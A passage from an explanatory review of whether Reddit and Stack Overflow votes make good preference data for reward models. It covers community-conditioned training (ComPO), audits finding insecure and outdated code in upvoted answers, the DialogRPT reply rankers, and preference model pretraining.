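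Neither result proves that the communities have different tastes. A model trained on cooking threads may fail on car repair because it can't tell a sound diagnosis from a bad one, even if cooks and mechanics both want accurate and practical advice. Stanford's example fits this explanation well, since the two subreddits clearly differ in subject but much less clearly in values. The range in accuracy could also come from how close the votes are. Pairs with nearly equal scores are harder to predict, so accuracy would be lower on a subreddit with many such pairs, even if its voters had ordinary tastes.

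Other evidence suggests that communities share more of their taste. In the WorldPM paper, Wang and colleagues found that preference pairs from different topic areas of Stack Exchange transferred about equally well. To separate taste from subject knowledge, researchers need communities that discuss the same subjects but disagree about what makes a good reply.

### Telling the model which community voted

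Kumar and colleagues built such a dataset, ComPRed, with 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five groups: science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Each group combines communities that overlap in subject but may differ in values, such as r/askliberal and r/Conservative. Just over half of the training pairs come from the gender and sexuality group.

The pairs follow SHP's timing rule, and the preferred comment must have at least twice the other's score. Kumar and colleagues kept at most five pairs per thread. They also discarded a pair if one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, which makes it less likely that length alone determines the label.

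Their method, ComPO, simply puts the subreddit's name in front of the question. The language model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, first learns to write the preferred comments. It then trains on the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. If *r* is the subreddit, *x* the question, *y_w* the preferred comment and *y_l* the other one, the loss for a pair is:

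$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid r, x)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_w \mid r, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid r, x)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_l \mid r, x)}\right)$$

Here *p_sft* is the probability the model assigned to a comment before this stage, *p_θ* is its current probability, and β controls how much the two may differ. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that a comment scores highly if training has made it more probable. Because *r* appears in every term, the model can learn to prefer one comment of a pair in r/Conservative and the other in r/askliberal. A pooled model has the same loss without *r*.

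Kumar and colleagues measured the benefit in two ways. They trained ordinary reward models with and without the subreddit's name and compared their accuracy on held-out pairs. They also had GPT-4 choose whether an answer from the ComPO model or one from a pooled DPO model would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The last column of the table shows how often a ComPO answer written for a random subreddit from the same group beat one written for the right subreddit.

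| Group | Reward accuracy without the name | Reward accuracy with the name | ComPO's wins over the pooled model | Wrong name's wins over the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

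Giving the reward models the community's name made very little difference. It helped most in the gender and sexuality group, where it corrected about 12 labels in every 1,000, while in science it corrected about one in every 1,000. If communities often disagreed about similar replies, the name should have helped more.

One reason the community's name added little may be that the question already reveals the community. A question about early retirement, for example, probably comes from a subreddit about early retirement. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the question and found that ComPO's advantage was smaller where the classifier was more confident. The small gain from the name is therefore weak evidence that communities agree, since the pooled model may have been adapting to each community without being told its name.

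The benefit is larger in the written answers, and using the wrong name did the most damage in politics, where one would expect communities to disagree. In finance it hardly mattered. But the comparisons are inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues also tested both models against a third, which was trained with the subreddit names but only to imitate the preferred comments. In history, ComPO beat that model 64.8% of the time and the pooled model beat it 65.4% of the time. If a single scale described the quality of all three, ComPO and the pooled model should have been about even, but ComPO won 62.3% of their direct comparisons. The other four groups showed the same inconsistency. The measured benefit of the name evidently depends on which model's answers GPT-4 uses for comparison, so the direct comparisons may exaggerate it.

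Human judges gave ComPO a smaller lead. Across eight subreddits, they thought its answer would get more upvotes in 46.5% of comparisons and the pooled model's in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The lead was largest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results were mixed in the history subreddits, where ComPO had done well with GPT-4. Judges also marked fewer of ComPO's answers as gibberish or repetitive (14.2%, against 18.8%), so part of its lead may come from more fluent writing rather than a better match to the community.

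The most direct way to test whether two communities share a taste would be to show the same two replies to voters in both. Kumar and colleagues expect r/askliberal and r/Conservative to vote very differently on identical comments, but their pairs for the two subreddits come from separate threads, so the dataset can't show how often the preferred reply would change from one community to the other. They also treat each subreddit as having a single taste, because Reddit doesn't reveal how individuals voted. Disagreement within a subreddit therefore appears only as a lower score for the disputed replies.

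### A broad public or a self-selected group

Supporters of votes as preference data can point to the number and variety of people involved. A quarter of American adults use Reddit, and no company chose them or told them what to value. OpenAI, by comparison, hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, few enough that one labeller's habits can affect a noticeable part of the data.

It is also hard to recruit judges who already know a community, as its voters do. Kumar and colleagues wanted members of each subreddit to judge its answers but couldn't find enough of them, so they recruited people who resembled the members, such as female Reddit users to judge r/AskWomen. Only 58% of these judges used the subreddit they assessed at least occasionally, and those new to it spent five to ten minutes reading its posts and scores beforehand. There were as few as three judges per subreddit,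 and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The objection is that thousands of similar people can't represent the groups that are missing. If retired people or those without a degree want a different kind of medical answer, collecting more votes from young graduates won't reveal it. A developer who hires annotators can ask about their age and education, recruit more from missing groups, or give some people's judgements more weight. Developers can't do any of this with a net score, because nobody outside Reddit can divide it by type of voter. Sampling subreddits equally, as *PrefPalette* does, doesn't change who votes within each one.

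Both views seem reasonable for different questions. When people want the same thing from an answer, such as a recipe for a cake that rises, it matters little that the voters are younger and better educated than the general population. Votes are least convincing as a measure of general preference in politics and other subjects where the winning answer depends on the community.

Pooling makes this worse because communities that supply more pairs have more influence. SHP has 41,646 pairs from changemyview and only 3,541 from AskHistorians. Suppose changemyview's voters prefer a bold reply to a cautious one 80% of the time, and AskHistorians' voters prefer the cautious one equally often. A model trained on both sets that couldn't distinguish them would learn that people prefer the bold reply 75% of the time. That figure reflects the number of eligible pairs in each subreddit, not how many people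 hold either view.

Giving the model a community's name avoids this compromise but requires someone to choose a community for each user. A person who asks a chatbot about immigration may not belong to any political subreddit, or may disagree with most members of the one they read. Kumar and colleagues warn that models adapted to a community could repeat its stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who hold minority views.

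## Whether Stack Overflow votes and accepted answers track correctness

Researchers can check Stack Overflow answers independently and compare the results with the votes, because code that crashes or exposes a password is faulty however many people upvote it. Reddit votes can't always be checked this way, since voters in two political subreddits can prefer different replies without either group being wrong. Most audits of Stack Overflow answers look for faults that software or a short set of rules can detect, such as insecure settings and outdated functions, so they don't show whether an answer solved the asker's problem.

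### Code that misuses a library

Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, built a tool called ExampleCheck to find API misuse in 217,818 Stack Overflow posts. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library of ready-made code offers to other programs. The tool searched 380,000 Java projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the usual way to call each function. It then flagged posts that departed from this pattern, for example by fetching an item from a list without checking that the list is long enough.

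ExampleCheck flagged 31% of the posts. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest.

*Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* (Reinhardt, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a manual check of 400 posts flagged for unusual API calls, which confirmed a real misuse in 289. If those 400 are typical, about 22% of all the posts contain a misuse that could crash a program or waste its resources.

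One of their examples is an accepted answer about reading a value from a JSON message, a common format for exchanging data. The code works if the value is present but crashes if it is missing, a case the asker may never have encountered. Reinhardt and colleagues found that many of the unreliable examples are simplified ones that work only on made-up input. A voter who wanted a quick illustration could reasonably upvote such an answer, even though pasting it into a product would introduce a bug.

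### Insecure code

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, examined 1,360 code snippets from answers about Android. Two reviewers compared the snippets with a list of known weaknesses, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled 420 snippets (31%) insecure. Another 342 snippets had nothing to do with security, and excluding them raises the rate to about 41%.

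Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, applied similar rules to Java code that appeared in more than one place on the site. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. The worst topic was SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. A common suggestion was to accept every security certificate, which removes the error message by turning off the check that a server is genuine.

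The two audits disagree about scores:

| Audit | Code in the answer | Mean score | Mean views | Score per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | secure | 4.8 | 4,341 | 1.11 |
| Fischer and colleagues | insecure | 4.4 | 8,117 | 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues | secure | 5 | 18,713 | 0.27 |
| Chen and colleagues | insecure | 14 | 36,580 | 0.38 |

In the earlier audit, insecure answers scored slightly lower than secure ones, although their pages had nearly twice as many views. In the later audit, insecure answers scored almost three times as high as secure ones on average. But a few very popular answers probably produced most of that gap, because the difference was not significant in a test that compares ranks instead of averages (p = 0.97).

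Stack Overflow counts views per question, not per answer, so the last column only roughly shows how many viewers approved of each answer. By this measure, insecure answers were about half as well liked as secure ones in the first audit and about 40% better liked in the second. Votes therefore seem to have no dependable relation to security.

Even so, these averages can't show how often a preference pair favours insecure code. Both audits pool answers to many questions, whereas a pair compares two answers to the same question. An insecure answer may score 40 because its question is popular, while a secure answer to the same question scores 60. To estimate the label error rate, researchers would need to find questions with both kinds of answer and count how often the insecure one scored higher.

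### Accepted answers

The acceptance mark records one asker's judgement, and it was no better than votes as a guide to security. Chen and colleagues found insecure code in 239 of 536 accepted answers (44.6%) and in 45.4% of the answers that were not accepted. Askell and colleagues give accepted answers a bonus worth about a doubling of the votes, which would have added no information about security in this sample.

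An audit of C, C++ and Android posts by Hong and colleagues also found little difference, with insecure code in 1.67% of accepted answers and 1.99% of the others. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, reran that audit on newer data and got 7.72% and 6.61%. The new figures deserve little weight because both are higher than the rerun's overall rate of 2.9%, which is impossible if they describe the same posts. The detection tool had also become unreliable, since only 11% of the flagged posts that Jallow and Bugiel checked were actually insecure.

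Askers are better placed to notice code that fails outright. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that, among people who commented that an answer was outdated, askers were more likely than others to quote an error message, probably because they had run the code. Acceptance may therefore be good evidence that an answer worked once, on the asker's computer and with the asker's data.

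Askers seldom change which answer they accept. The same study covered 52,177 answers that someone had called outdated, 44% of which were accepted, and found no case of an asker moving the acceptance mark to another answer. A count of zero is suspicious and may partly reflect how the public data tracks changes, but switching is surely rare. In one thread that Chen and colleagues describe, the asker wanted a simple way to encrypt text and in 2011 accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure method. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013.

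The accepted answer is not always the highest-scoring one, and these audits don't show which is more often right when the two differ, because they compare accepted answers with all the others rather than with the top-voted one. The asker may have tested the accepted answer, but voters can respond to flaws discovered years later. A fair test would have to account for the extra votes accepted answers got from being pinned to the top.

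### Answers that go out of date

An answer can be correct when people vote for it and wrong a few years later. One example is advice to use MD5, which computes a digital fingerprint of a file or password. Attackers exploited its weaknesses in 2012, yet Chen and colleagues found that the number of answers suggesting it peaked in 2014. The upvotes on such answers remain, and the final score doesn't show whether people cast them before or after the advice became wrong.

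Zhang and colleagues found their 52,177 outdated answers by searching comments for words such as "deprecated" and "obsolete". A manual check found this method right about 75% of the time. Answers most often became outdated because of changes to libraries (32%) or programming languages (31%). About 64% of the outdated answers still worked for people with older software, so an outdated answer is often no longer the best choice rather than wrong.

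Of the answers that commenters called outdated, 58% got the first such comment within 24 hours of being posted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of these answers were probably outdated from the start. The share is likely lower among outdated answers in general, because answers attract close attention when they are new, and one that goes out of date five years later may never get a comment. *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined from GitHub* cites an earlier check of 200 accepted posts, in which 86 used deprecated functions. Other users had reported only three of the 86.

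SHP-2's timing rule partly protects against old votes, although Stanford designed it to deal with exposure. Suppose an answer from 2010 has a score of 200, a new version of the software breaks it in 2015, and a correct answer from 2016 has a score of 60. SHP-2 leaves the pair out because the higher-scoring answer came first. WorldPM, which has no such rule, labels the broken answer as preferred. If the newer answer eventually reaches 250, both datasets label the pair correctly. The rule doesn't help when the outdated answer was posted later, which can happen if its author was using old software.

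### Why faulty answers keep their votes

Many faults don't show up in ordinary use. Code that accepts every certificate still connects to the server, so a voter who tries it sees that it solves the problem. The secure alternative is longer and more likely to fail on the first try. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason insecure answers attract votes, along with the fact that these answers are older and that standard libraries still support weak methods.

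A small calculation shows how many readers would have to notice a flaw to change the result. Suppose 1,000 people read a short insecure answer and a longer secure one. The secure answer gets upvotes from 8% of them. Of the readers who don't notice the flaw, 12% upvote the insecure answer, and of those who do notice it, 12% downvote it. If *n* is the share who notice, the insecure answer's net score is:

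$$120(1-n) - 120n = 120(1-2n)$$

The secure answer's score is 80, so the insecure answer stays ahead as long as fewer than one in six readers recognise the problem. If one in ten does, the insecure answer leads 96 to 80.

Commenters can warn others, but a warning doesn't remove earlier upvotes, and its author has only one downvote to cast. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure answers with a warning had a mean score of 15.5, while those without one averaged 6.2. The warnings probably didn't cause the higher scores. Answers with warnings also had about 65% more views, and an answer that more people see is more likely to reach someone who can spot the flaw. (Both averages are above the 4.4 reported for insecure answers in general, so they must come from a different selection of snippets.)

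Warnings are also unevenly spread across similar answers. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers in the study by Chen and colleagues had 32 members. One included a warning from its author, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had neither. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

The site's other remedy is to let users correct answers by editing them. Zhang and colleagues read 669 outdated answers and found that users had updated 20.5% of them and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average of 118 days. Users had updated an even smaller share of the answers that cite officially replaced internet standards, 611 of 10,793. *Characterizing Architecture Related Posts and Their Usefulness in Stack Overflow* (2023) describes a survey in which half of the site's top answerers knew of outdated code in answers, but users rarely or never fixed it.

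Security flaws follow much the same pattern. Jallow and Bugiel classified almost 4 million comments on about 3.1 million posts as relevant to security. Only 3% of those posts also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of posts with security edits must be higher, because users left the description blank for more than two thirds of code edits. But Jallow and Bugiel also reran Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* and found that 81% of the snippets with a detectable weakness had never been revised, compared with 69% in the original study. The rerun used a newer version of the scanning software, so the increase doesn't prove that users have become less diligent.

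When Jallow and Bugiel repeated an audit of Python answers with data from 2022 instead of 2018, the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. They used the same software and had reproduced the original figures with the original data. But the amount of code that met the audit's conditions also fell by more than half, even though the number of answers rose, so edits to answers may not be the main reason for the improvement.

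Answers can be edited after people vote on them, so the votes may not reflect the current text. One C++ answer from January 2013 had three weaknesses, and by July 2020 someone had fixed two of them. A dataset that uses the current text would pair the improved code with votes cast on the faulty version. This does little harm if the answer was already preferred, but an answer that people downvoted for a bug may keep its low score after the bug is fixed. A reward model would then learn to score the corrected code lower.

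### Errors that people miss when comparing answers

People might favor faulty answers less often if they examined answers side by side instead of voting in passing. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* with 12 programmers, most of them students. For each Stack Overflow question, the programmers saw one answer written by a person and one by ChatGPT, in the same format and in random order. They rated both and chose the one they preferred. They could run the code and search the web, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

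The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, the free version in 2023. In a separate analysis of 517 questions, Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of the model's answers. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind, but the experiment's findings about human judges depend less on which model was used.

Participants leaned towards the better source, preferring the human answer 65% of the time and rating human answers as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT. But they failed to recognise an incorrect answer 39% of the time, even though they all tested some code. Seven of the 12 said that clear and thorough explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how well participants knew the topic and whether they missed errors.

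When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions the researchers had chosen, so about 62.5% of those picks would have been wrong even if participants had ignored correctness. With only about 20 such picks, the difference could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer because it was correct.

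These labels came from people who were asked to give them, so replacing votes with annotators doesn't by itself solve the problem. A developer could, however, give annotators more time or require them to run the code. The participants in this study had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each.

### What a reward model can learn about truth

A reward model can learn about correctness from a preference pair only if one answer is right, the other is wrong, and voters can tell which is right. If both answers are right, the label reflects something else, such as clarity or length. Suppose 30% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and voters favour the right one in 80% of these. Then 24% of all pairs reward correctness and 6% reward an error. The model can still learn a general preference for correct answers if it can recognise them from the text. If voters favour the right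 answer only half the time, the pairs that reward correctness and those that reward errors cancel out, and more data won't help.

How often votes favor the correct answer probably varies a lot by kind of error. Code that doesn't run should lose votes, because anyone who tries it finds out. For security, the audits suggest close to an even split. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to prefer short code that makes an error message disappear over a longer solution that keeps a safety check.

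Preference pairs usually contain a question and two answers, without the comments that voters could read below them. These comments may correct a popular but outdated answer, and Zhang and colleagues report that 45% of the comments about outdated answers included a solution. The training data then includes the outdated answer and its high score but not the correction.

Researchers could use a keyword search to drop any pair whose preferred answer has a comment calling it insecure or obsolete. At the 75% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured, about a quarter of the removals would be mistakes, but losing those pairs would matter little in a dataset of millions. This filter would miss faults that nobody mentioned. Automatic checkers such as ExampleCheck can find some of those, but ExampleCheck's rules cover only 100 popular Java functions.

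Errors are harder to find outside programming. A scanner can check a call to a Java library, but not an explanation on Stack Exchange's physics site or one of SHP's Reddit comments on medicine, law or history. Stanford warns that SHP's labels are meant to reflect helpfulness and that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one. A reward model trained on these labels can learn which explanations readers find helpful, but a developer who needs accurate answers has to check the facts separately.

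## Ranking dialogue responses by Reddit feedback

Before researchers used votes to train AI assistants, Gao and colleagues at Microsoft Research used them to improve chatbots for casual conversation, which often gave relevant but dull replies. The team trained a set of models called DialogRPT (Dialog Ranking Pretrained Transformers) to score candidate replies so that a chatbot could pick the most engaging one.

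### Earlier predictions of comment scores

Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015), in *Talking to the crowd*, tried to predict which Reddit comments would score highest. To limit the effect of timing, they ranked comments within sets of ten posted consecutively in the same thread. Their data came from six subreddits, including askscience and worldnews.

Averaged over the six subreddits, a random guess picked a top-scoring comment 17.5% of the time (more than 10%, because comments often tied). A model that used only each comment's timing and position in the discussion was right 24.9% of the time. Adding features of the text and the author raised this to only 26.6%, and made predictions worse in AskMen and worldnews. Even among neighbouring comments, timing and position improved predictions more than the added features did.

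Disliked comments were easier to recognise. In a separate test on balanced data, a classifier distinguished positive from negative scores 79.6% of the time on average, but high from medium scores only 61.7%. On Askscience, it distinguished positive from negative scores only 44.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. SHP leaves out comments with negative scores, so a reward model trained on it has to learn the harder distinction.

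*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) reports that later comments tended to score higher in AskReddit, science, news and 4chan, and lower in the other communities it examined. AskReddit posts often stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more, which can bring in new readers. In a community like that, a later comment may well get more exposure than an earlier one, contrary to the assumption behind SHP's timing rule.

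### Three kinds of feedback

Gao and colleagues measured the response to a comment by the number of direct replies (Width), the length of the longest chain of replies below it (Depth), and its upvotes minus its downvotes (Updown). Suppose a comment has 17 upvotes, 3 downvotes and three direct replies, one of which has a reply of its own. Its Width is 3, its Depth is 2 and its Updown is 14.

Width and Depth have a rank correlation of 0.86, partly because a comment with no direct replies has no chain below it either. Updown has a correlation of only 0.35 with Width and 0.33 with Depth. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a comment may feel that an upvote is enough and so don't reply.

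The pairing rules described earlier, including the one-hour limit, apply to all three kinds of feedback. Paired comments must meet the minimum gap in both raw count and rank among their siblings. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes can be the worse one in a pair but never the better one.

The paper gives a total of 133 million pairs, but fewer than a third of them come from votes:

| What the model learns to pick | Pairs (millions) |
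|---|---|
| The comment with more direct replies | 22.3 |
| The comment with the longer chain below it | 25.1 |
| The comment with the higher net votes | 40.7 |
| A real reply over a random comment | 40.7 |
| A person's reply over a machine-written one | 5.3 |

### Training and accuracy

Each model reads the conversation so far, *c*, and a reply, *r*, and produces a single number, *h*(*c*, *r*). If *r⁺* is the reply with more feedback and *r⁻* the other one, the loss for a batch of pairs is:

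$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(h(c_i, r_i^+) - h(c_i, r_i^-)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, summed instead of averaged. DialogRPT is therefore a set of reward models, although the paper doesn't use that term. Gao and colleagues suggested using the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning but left this for future work.

Each model has about 355 million parameters and starts from DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. Training ran for around 70 hours and processed about 330,000 pairs an hour, or roughly 23 million pairs in total. At that rate, the vote model stopped improving after training on little more than half of its data.

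The training pairs date from 2011 and 2012 and the test pairs from 2013. Gao and colleagues compared DialogRPT with several simpler ways of choosing the reply with more feedback. Two of these use perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. One uses the perplexity of the reply given the conversation, and the reverse version uses the perplexity of the conversation given the reply. Another method, the word baseline, scores a reply by how much feedback comments containing the same words usually get.

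| Method | Direct replies | Depth | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Reverse perplexity | 57.1% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| Length | 59.5% | 54.3% | 53.1% |
| Words | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| DialogRPT | 75.2% | 69.5% | 68.3% |

Perplexity was useless for predicting votes, so people do not necessarily like the replies to which a language model assigns high probability. Length was much more useful for predicting direct replies than for predicting votes. DialogRPT beat the word baseline by 11 points, which shows that its vote predictions depend on more than a list of popular words.

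The models also predicted kinds of feedback they were not trained on. The model trained on direct replies chose the comment with more votes 60.1% of the time, about eight percentage points less often than the model trained on votes. The model trained on votes chose the comment with more direct replies 65.9% of the time.

All three models could barely tell a real reply from a random comment, with accuracies between 51% and 53%. This is probably because both comments in a training pair answer the same parent. Both are usually relevant, so the model never has to learn whether a reply fits the conversation. SHP's pairs have the same limitation. The limitation matters little if all the candidate replies are on topic, but chatbots of the time often produced off-topic replies.

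### Adding a human-like score

To fill this gap, Gao and colleagues trained another model to recognise real human replies. The first version, trained with only random comments as wrong examples, scored DialoGPT's text above a person's 59% of the time, presumably because the machine-written replies were closely tied to the conversation. After training on machine-written examples as well, the model scored the human reply higher in 88.0% of such pairs and the real reply above a random one in 86.4%. Its accuracy at predicting votes was 52.2%, little better than chance.

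The combined score multiplies the human-like score, π₀, by a weighted sum of the three feedback scores:

$$s_{\text{prefer}}(r \mid c) = \pi_0(r \mid c) \sum_{K} w_K\, s_K(r \mid c)$$

Here *K* stands for direct replies, depth or votes, and each *s_K* is the matching model's output converted to a value between 0 and 1. Because the human-like score multiplies everything else, a reply that looks artificial or irrelevant gets a low total even if its feedback scores are high.

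Gao and colleagues then tested the scores against elicited labels. For each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, five judges chose the one they would rather send or receive. They had fitted the weights to the same kind of judgements, using a separate portion of the data.

| Score | Agreement with the judges |
|---|---|
| Reverse perplexity | 54.8% |
| Three feedback scores only | 62.9% |
| Human-like score × direct replies | 74.9% |
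| Human-like score × depth | 76.2% |
| Human-like score × votes | 76.0% |
| Human-like score × all three | 79.2% |

The feedback scores alone agreed with the judges more often than chance, which is direct evidence that Reddit feedback carries some information about preferences outside Reddit. But most of the final accuracy seems to come from the human-like score. Adding it raised agreement by 16 points, and the choice of feedback signal then made almost no difference. The paper gives no result for the human-like score alone, so how much the votes contribute to the final accuracy is unknown.

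Gao and colleagues conclude that votes match human preference better than the other signals do, but their evidence is thin. With the human-like score included, the correlations with the judges' choices were 0.470 for votes, 0.467 for depth and 0.465 for direct replies, each with a standard error of about 0.013.

### Replies reward questions more than votes do

The models differ more clearly in the kind of comment they favour. Gao and colleagues scored several replies to a person who says they love natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text:

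| Reply | Direct replies | Depth | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees in two words | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Agrees and gives a reason | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Asks how it works | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Asks if anyone can recommend a review paper | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Links to a free textbook | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Asking how the field works gets the highest score for depth because it invites a long discussion. The request for a paper gets the highest score for direct replies, since many people could each suggest one. The textbook gets the highest score for votes because readers can thank the poster with a click. Removing the link lowers the textbook reply's score only slightly, so the model isn't simply rewarding web addresses.

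The word baseline showed a similar pattern. Question marks and words such as "why" and "how" were typical of comments that started long conversations. Comments with more votes tended to contain links and words like "our" and "we", while "lol" and "awesome" were typical of comments that received less of every kind of feedback.

A reply count therefore measures how much a comment gives people to respond to. A provocative or mistaken comment could also draw a long argument, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this. Net votes are a safer guide here because people who object to a comment can downvote it, whereas an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

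When Gao and colleagues fitted the three feedback scores to the judges' choices, votes received a weight of 1.0, depth 0.48 and direct replies −0.50. They interpret the negative weight as a dislike of replies aimed at too broad an audience. But depth and direct replies are so closely correlated that their weights are hard to estimate separately, and a positive weight on one can largely cancel a negative weight on the other.

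### Use in Alexa Prize chatbots

Microsoft released the code, the data and a trained model for each task, and several teams in the Alexa Prize tried them. In this Amazon competition, university teams built chatbots that talked with users of the Alexa voice assistant. The chatbots typically produced several candidate replies and needed a ranker to choose one.

Teams had used similar signals before DialogRPT. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) trained a ranker on the length of Alexa Prize conversations instead of on users' ratings. *An Ensemble Dialogue System for Facts-Based Sentence Generation* (2019) treated Reddit replies with scores over 100 as good examples, so DialogRPT was not quite the first use of Reddit votes in a dialogue system, although its paper suggests it was. A fixed threshold favours replies in busy threads. DialogRPT avoids this by comparing replies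 that share a parent.

The chatbot in *Alquist 4.0* (2021) used DialoGPT to write replies when users said something its designers hadn't planned for. In tests, a model trained on Reddit feedback ranked five candidate replies, and the team evaluated the top one. The live system later generated only three candidates, to shorten the wait for users.

In *Proto*, Saha, Das and colleagues (2021) kept only the human-like scorer from DialogRPT and combined it with a second ranker trained on conversations. They don't explain why they left out the feedback models. Their data give one reason to be cautious about engagement as a goal, because users' ratings rose with conversation length up to a point and then fell. Saha and colleagues attribute the fall to repeated topics.

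Independent tests of DialogRPT were mostly discouraging. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic measures with human ratings. DialogRPT's rank correlation with ratings of single replies was about 0.2 or lower on seven of nine datasets, and slightly negative on two of those. Its best result, 0.53, came from a dataset that mixed human replies with those of a simple chatbot, where recognising human writing would help.

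In *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023) tested the models separately on 89 choices from their chatbot, Athena. They counted a choice as correct if an annotator had marked the chosen candidate as a good next response.

| Ranker | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| DialogRPT, votes | 29.2% |
| DialogRPT, human or machine | 38.2% |
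| DialogRPT, real or random reply | 42.7% |
| DialogRPT, direct replies | 46.1% |
| DialogRPT, depth | 47.2% |
| Athena's hand-written rules | 56.2% |
| Ranker trained on Athena's annotations | 70.8% |

The vote model did about as well as random guessing. Athena's annotated examples had 3.4 candidates on average, so a random choice would be right at least 29% of the time if the test cases were typical. The hand-written rules were mainly meant to keep the chatbot on topic, which the feedback models had never learned to do.

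Questions may explain why the reply-based models did better. In the two sets of candidates that Harrison and colleagues print, all five top-rated candidates ask the user something, and eight of the other nine are trivia. A model that predicts replies would rank the questions higher, while one that predicts votes might rank an interesting fact higher. The researchers and their lab-mates did the annotation, with one judgement per set, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

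Rankers trained on elicited labels were a better fit for these chatbots. In a live test with 6,358 conversations, Athena's new ranker raised the average rating from 3.64 out of 5 under the old rules to 3.77. Average length also rose from 15 turns to 25, but this increase may be exaggerated. The new ranker's group included only conversations in which it chose at least one response, and longer conversations gave it more chances to do so.

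Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, tested whether the Reddit training still helped once human labels were available. Annotators at Amazon labeled about 96,000 candidate replies from 1,501 conversations as appropriate or not. The best released DialogRPT model, which was trained to reject random comments, ranked an appropriate reply first 48.1% of the time. Further training on the new labels raised this to 64.7%. BERT, a general language model not trained on Reddit feedback, reached 65.9% after training on the same labels.

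The annotators judged only whether a reply was relevant and consistent with what the chatbot had said before. Votes might still help choose between two replies that both pass this test, as pairs from a Reddit thread usually would, but Hedayatnia and colleagues didn't ask annotators which of two appropriate replies they preferred.

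## Pretraining reward models on forum votes

In Amazon's study of chatbot replies, training on Reddit feedback brought no clear benefit once the models had learned from about 96,000 human labels. Many projects have only a few thousand elicited labels, and votes may help them more. In preference model pretraining, a developer first trains a reward model on millions of pairs built from votes and then fine-tunes it on the small set of elicited labels.

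### The first experiments

Askell and colleagues introduced the method in 2021. They took language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and trained each on one pass through a set of pairs of better and worse texts. They used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia, and also tested a mixture of all three that was about 70% Stack Exchange. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, not from votes, and the restored text counted as better than the vandalised text.

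They then fine-tuned the models on seven smaller datasets, none of which looks much like a forum thread. One contains pairs of summaries ranked by paid workers. Another, HellaSwag, tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a described event, and the other five test ethical judgement.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the mixture clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. This fits the idea that the pretraining pairs substitute for elicited labels and so matter less when there are more of those labels.

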